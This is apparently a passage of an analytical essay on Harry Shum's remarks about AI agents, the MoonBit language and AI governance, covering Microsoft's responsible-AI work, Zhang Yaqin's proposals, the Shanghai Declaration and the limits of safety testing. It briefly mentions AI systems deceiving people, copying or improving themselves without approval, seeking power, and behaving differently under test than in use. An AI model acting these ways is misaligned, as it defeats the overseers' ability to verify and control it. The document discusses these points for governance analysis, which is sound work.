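At a success rate of 2.5%, the expected time with the agent is 12.2 hours, longer than doing the work without it. At 41.3% it is 7.8 hours, a saving of about a third. Ignoring its price, the agent becomes worth using at a success rate of about 9%, which the best scores passed in little more than a year. But if checking takes five hours instead of one, the saving disappears even at 41.3%. A company that can check work quickly can therefore use an agent long before one that can't, even if both have the same model. This supports Shum's advice to design the workflow and not just wait for a better model.

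At the 2026 IDEA conference, the entrepreneur Yao Song (姚颂) described a test in which his team kept a specialised robot model, π0.5, for the movements and added GPT-6 Astra to plan and supervise. 智东西 reports that the success rate on a complex task rose from 11% to 92.63%, but the system needed 32 seconds for every frame, and one test cost $140,000. Adding a powerful model did suddenly make the robot competent, which Shum had said would not happen with whole workflows, but no factory could use the system at that speed and price.

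Chinese companies that build agents were still describing similar obstacles in July 2026. 智东西's *好多人啊！Agent大会燃爆杭州，只讲干货不画饼* (2026) reports on an agent conference in Hangzhou that the outlet helped to organise. Hao Jianye (郝建业), a professor at Tianjin University and founder of MemoraX AI, named three obstacles: using tools continuously in real tasks, memory that improves with experience, and long-term safety and control. His company works on memory, so he has an interest in the second. Even so, these are mostly the kind of problems Shum expected, and they persisted while scores on the index rose quickly.

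### When the user is a machine

In his November 2026 keynote, Shum said that agents could already handle people's everyday business, according to 智东西. His interest had moved to the software underneath them. AI was becoming the main writer of code, so programming languages no longer had to suit only human programmers. 网易 reports his view that an agent's choice of language will strongly affect how good its software can be.

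IDEA had a related product, as it usually does at these events. Its programming language MoonBit, which a team led by Zhang Hongbo (张宏波) started in October 2022, reached version 1.0. The team had Claude Opus 5.5 write a database engine in MoonBit and in Rust, an established language, in three rounds of about 500 tests each. The pass rates were nearly the same, and MoonBit used 12% fewer tokens, although by the team's account the model's training data contained only 1% as much MoonBit code as Rust code. This is a promising result for a young language, but three rounds are few, the developers ran the comparison themselves, and neither report gives the variation in token counts between rounds.

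MoonBit's approach to checking may matter more than the tokens. As agents write more code, people can't review it line by line. 智东西 explains that with MoonBit, a developer can state what a program may receive and what it should produce, the AI helps write a proof that the code meets those conditions, and a separate tool checks the proof. The person still decides what the program is for. But the proof covers only the conditions the developer wrote down, so a mistake in them would pass the check.

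IDEA also showed a prototype device meant to protect people who use agents. An agent applying for a job, for example, has to read and edit a CV, search for vacancies and submit the application through a browser, and it may pass the applicant's phone and identity numbers through several outside services. The device removes unneeded private details before anything reaches a model in the cloud, and it keeps passwords and tool use on the owner's side. Its parts cost less than 1,000 yuan. According to 网易, Wang Jiaping (王嘉平), who leads the work, argued that users' trust determines how much data and access they give an agent, and therefore how much it can do for them.

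## AI governance: what Shum asks for and what he leaves open

Shum said much less about governing AI than about building it. According to Huanqiu, he told the Bund audience that they must take governance seriously and build responsible AI as the technology's disruptive power becomes visible. He added that "we" need new governance frameworks and systems for conditions in different countries and regions. He left two questions open. He asked the Bund audience what technical means and foresight people have for building a new system from a global perspective, and at the IDEA conference two months later he asked whether AI could turn economic growth into human well-being.

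Shum's one real proposal, for new governance frameworks, is ambiguous. Chinese nouns don't show whether they are singular or plural, so 治理框架和体系 could mean one framework flexible enough for every country or a separate one for each. A single framework would require governments to agree on its contents, while separate ones would only have to be compatible. His next sentence, about a global system, makes the single-framework reading slightly more likely.

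Huanqiu's report contains nothing from Shum about loss of control, specific laws or unemployment. The question about well-being touches on jobs indirectly, since an economy can grow while many people's wages fall. He had said more about laws and jobs in English, while he was at Microsoft.

### Responsible AI at Microsoft

In January 2018, Shum and Brad Smith, then Microsoft's president and chief legal officer, signed the foreword to *The Future Computed* (2018), Microsoft's book about AI and society. Their teams wrote the rest, according to their blog post of the same name (Smith and Shum, 2018). The book sets out six principles: AI systems should be fair, reliable and safe, private and secure, inclusive, transparent, and accountable. These principles developed from a set that Microsoft dates to 2016. Shum helped present them to the public, but there is no evidence that he devised them.

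The foreword is more specific than anything in the reports of Shum's 2024 speeches. Smith and Shum rejected the view that ethical principles and good practice would be enough, calling it "unrealistic and even misguided". They argued that some people will use any new technology to cause harm, as criminals used the postal service for mail fraud. They wanted "a new generation of laws", but only after the technology had matured, society had agreed on principles, and developers had worked out how to apply them, in that order. They expected this to take more than a couple of years but less than two decades. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, six and a half years after the foreword. The drawback of their sequence is that products reach the public before there are rules, and companies have years to establish practices that lawmakers may later adopt.

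Smith and Shum declined to predict whether AI would create more jobs than it eliminated. They used the car to show why such forecasts fail. Horses had eaten about a quarter of American farm output, so when cars replaced them, farmers switched to other crops, prices fell and rural banks suffered. But cars also helped to create consumer credit and modern advertising. Smith and Shum recommended changing employment law to cover people who work through services such as Uber.

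Much of this may be Smith's thinking. A footnote credits the horse example to an article Smith co-wrote, and he repeated the call for new laws on his own later that year, according to Microsoft's *5 takeaways from Brad Smith’s speech at the RISE conference* (2018).

Shum's own remarks from the period are mostly about bias. In an interview for Axios' *Microsoft tries to write the book on AI* (2018), he said that bias could enter through the data, the model or the training, even when nobody intended it. He wanted "shipping criteria", tests that an AI system would have to pass before release, as Microsoft products already did for accessibility, but admitted that "we're not there yet". That June he told graduates at the University of Washington that his concern was AI bias, while many people worried about losing jobs or robots taking over (GeekWire, 2018).

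In March 2019, Shum promised that Microsoft would add an ethics review to its checks for privacy, security and accessibility "one day very soon", according to Cosmic Log's *Microsoft to add AI ethics to product checklist* (2019). At the same event, he said the industry had already failed to anticipate flaws and troublesome uses of its technology. MIT Technology Review's *Tech companies must anticipate the looming risks as AI gets creative* gives face recognition as an example.

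Microsoft's AI ethics committee, Aether, had been developing such a review. GeekWire reports that Shum and Smith led the committee. But Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft research director, writes in his history *Aether Committee* that he and Smith founded it in 2016 and that he chaired it. Horvitz is the better source on who ran the committee. Shum, as head of the AI division, was probably a senior sponsor.

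In 2017, an Aether working group defined which AI projects were "sensitive". A project qualifies if its use or misuse has a significant probability of doing one of the following:

- causing someone serious physical or psychological injury
- affecting a person's legal position or life opportunities, such as access to credit, housing or a job
- restricting human rights

A committee examines these projects before deployment, and Microsoft has turned down some customers' requests or limited what it would provide because of these reviews. A new Office of Responsible AI took over the process after 2019 and wrote a standard that turns the six principles into requirements for product teams. This is close to what Shum had asked for, although it relies on a committee's judgement as well as tests.

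### From products to states

A review like this works because Microsoft controls its own releases. It can refuse a sale, but the customer can still go to a competitor. Smith made this point in 2018 when he asked whether people wanted a world "where only ethical people create ethical AI". Horvitz's 2022 slides list company self-regulation as one level of governance, followed by professional and standards bodies, national laws, and international agreements. A national law can bind all the companies in one market, but no authority can impose a rule between states, so governments have to agree on what the rule means, how to check compliance, and what to do when someone breaks it.

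Face recognition illustrates the difference. A company can satisfy a fairness test by measuring how often its system misidentifies people from different groups and delaying the release until the error rates are similar. But a government that wants to track its critics would also prefer an accurate system, and the test doesn't address whether the police should have one at all. Countries disagree about that, and better engineering won't change it. At the Bund, Shum moved from responsible AI, which companies know how to work on, to a global system, a problem they can't solve by themselves.

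### Two events in Hong Kong

Shum already had some experience of the international debate through a two-day forum on AI cooperation and governance, held by HKUST and Tsinghua University in December 2023. Its theme was "Developing a Global Framework for AI Governance". The programme (HKUST, 2023) lists Shum and Xue Lan (薛澜), who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, as chairs of the academic committee, and Zhang Yaqin as a member.

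Shum gave a five-minute welcome, probably in English, since the programme marks the Mandarin speeches and his is unmarked. In the remarks HKUST published, he said AI had advanced further than anyone could have imagined ten years earlier. He called it equally crucial to consider its "societal repercussions" and to establish "some guiding principles and framework". The programme's introduction is closer to what he said at the Bund. It attributes countries' different regulatory goals largely to culture and context, and calls for a multilateral effort despite those differences.

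The forum also covered risks that are missing from the reports of his speeches. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, spoke about managing the risks of frontier AI, and people from Anthropic and xAI took part in an afternoon on safety. As a chair of the academic committee, Shum must have known about these arguments, but we can't tell from that whether he agreed with them.

The other event was a symposium where he discussed open source with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. HKUST gives no exact date, but its report mentions the Hong Kong government's October 2023 Policy Address. This conversation may also have been in English. LeCun argued that AI platforms had to be open because AI would become shared infrastructure, like the internet. Shum agreed that "open source is a good thing" but expected the industry to split. He said the market leader would keep its model closed for financial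 reasons, while the company in second place would struggle to decide whether to open its own or compete directly. He also said that laws and regulatory mechanisms would take time.

This is one of his more useful remarks on governance, because it explains behaviour by incentives. It fits LeCun's employer, which trailed OpenAI and let others download its Llama models. It may also apply to countries, since one that is behind the leader can win users through open release. At WAIC in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang offered to increase China's open-source efforts, according to Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. But open release also makes governance harder, because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied, so any testing has to happen before publication.

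### Zhang's recommendations and the Shanghai Declaration

Zhang Yaqin was much more concrete three months before the Bund speech. His *人工智能发展的一些观点* (2024) is mostly about the future of AI and driverless cars, but it ends with five recommendations on governance:

1. Sort large models into tiers, evaluate the most advanced ones, and set strict standards for risky uses such as medicine and driving.
2. Label AI-generated content and digital humans, as publishers label advertisements, and link every robot to a person or company that is responsible for it.
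3. Spend at least 10% of investment in large models on research into AI risks.
4. Set red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or improperly seek power.
5. Coordinate internationally, through joint laboratories and common standards.

Putting 10% of investment into safety would be a large increase. China Daily's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024) reports that Zhou Bowen (周伯文), director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, estimated the share at only 1%. By that estimate, a developer investing 1 billion yuan would have to raise its safety spending from 10 million yuan to 100 million. A company could still evade the target easily by counting all its reliability research as safety work, even though that research also makes a model easier to sell. The red line on self-improvement has a similar gap. If a manager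 approves an agent once and it then spends months improving the code that trains its successor, it is unclear whether people have approved each improvement. Both are drafting problems, and Zhang's proposals are at least specific.

Shum and Xue Lan had also helped write "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which appeared in *Science* in May 2024, according to Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management (清华大学公共管理学院, 2024).

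Shum's remarks are closer to the official Chinese position of that summer. The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024), which came out of WAIC in July, supports the United Nations as the main channel for AI governance. It encourages countries to write laws "in light of their national conditions", with a system of testing based on levels of risk. It also favours using AI to prevent AI risks and promises to monitor and mitigate the effects on employment. Shum's points about different countries and technical means both have counterparts in the declaration, but Huanqiu's account of his speech does not include the UN, the risk levels or the promise on employment.

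The declaration is also vague. It uses "we" without listing signatories, and it sets no deadlines or penalties. Its respect for national conditions conflicts with the global system Shum asked about. If each country defines its own risk levels, a model could count as low-risk in one and high-risk in another, and neither country would have a reason to trust the other's tests.

Critics can fairly object that Shum named no rule, institution or threshold. He had reasons to be brief, since he was giving a keynote to industry and governance was only one of the eight themes attributed to the speech. Journalists may also have left out details. But he could have been specific without speaking at length. Zhang also treated governance as one topic among several and still gave a number, and in 2018 Shum himself needed only one sentence to say that AI systems should pass tests before release. He could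 have asked the companies at the Bund for the same thing. He may have had little to gain from being specific, given his government advisory posts and his institute's dependence on business partners.

### What technical means can do

Shum's question about technical means is better than his proposals, because international agreements often fail when governments can't check what others are doing. Xue Lan described part of the difficulty in March 2024, according to a China Development Research Foundation record of a seminar in Beijing. He said that governments don't fully understand the technology's risks, companies don't know what worries governments most, and sometimes neither knows about the same issue.

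Aether had already produced one technical method. In 2019 it started a project to certify where images and recordings come from, which contributed to the Content Credentials standard. A camera or program attaches a cryptographically signed record to a file, and software in any country can detect later changes that don't match the record. This didn't require a treaty, and according to Horvitz, more than 100 companies have joined the coalition behind the standard. But a forger can leave the record out, so the method is better at confirming genuine material than at exposing fakes.

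Jiang Xiaojuan (江小涓), a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, came closest to answering Shum directly. In *分布式AI治理* (2025), she argues that international declarations have achieved little because they aim for universal, centralised rules, while companies understand their own products better than regulators do. She proposes "distributed governance", in which groups with similar aims adopt common rules and use technology to assure each other that they are complying. Reputation and market pressure would encourage others to join. This could work for content labels, where members benefit from being trusted. It is less promising for dangerous models, since the developers who most need watching have the least reason to join. Jiang accepts that governments must still deal with serious harms.

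Testing has limits too. Suppose a model crosses a red line in one of every 1,000 runs. The probability that *n* independent test runs will catch it at least once is

1 − 0.999^*n*

With 100 runs, the probability is about 10%. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 runs. Two countries could both certify the model as safe after very different amounts of testing, so they would need to agree on the method before accepting each other's certificates. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

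Governments and scientists took up parts of this problem in 2025. At that year's WAIC, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters tentatively in Shanghai, and the conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. In Geopolitechs' translation, the plan includes sharing threat information and mutual recognition of safety-testing platforms, which partly answer Shum's question. The plan also backs a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI at the UN. The General Assembly established both in August 2025, but neither has the power to inspect a company's models.

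A group of scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao went further in the Shanghai Consensus, published the evening before the conference opened. In response to evidence that AI systems can deceive people, they called for outside testing before deployment, red lines that countries can verify, and an international body with the technical ability to coordinate the work. As a statement by scientists, it doesn't bind any government.

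National policies have since moved towards faster development. A 2026 report from Fudan University describes the United States as loosening regulation and trying to limit what states can require. The European Union has been reducing the procedural burden of its AI Act, and Britain has postponed legislation. China has issued a second version of its AI safety framework while promoting AI across its economy, and India, Brazil and Malaysia are trying to build national AI systems. Countries are developing different frameworks, as Shum said they might need to, but they have made much less progress on a system for checking one another's models.
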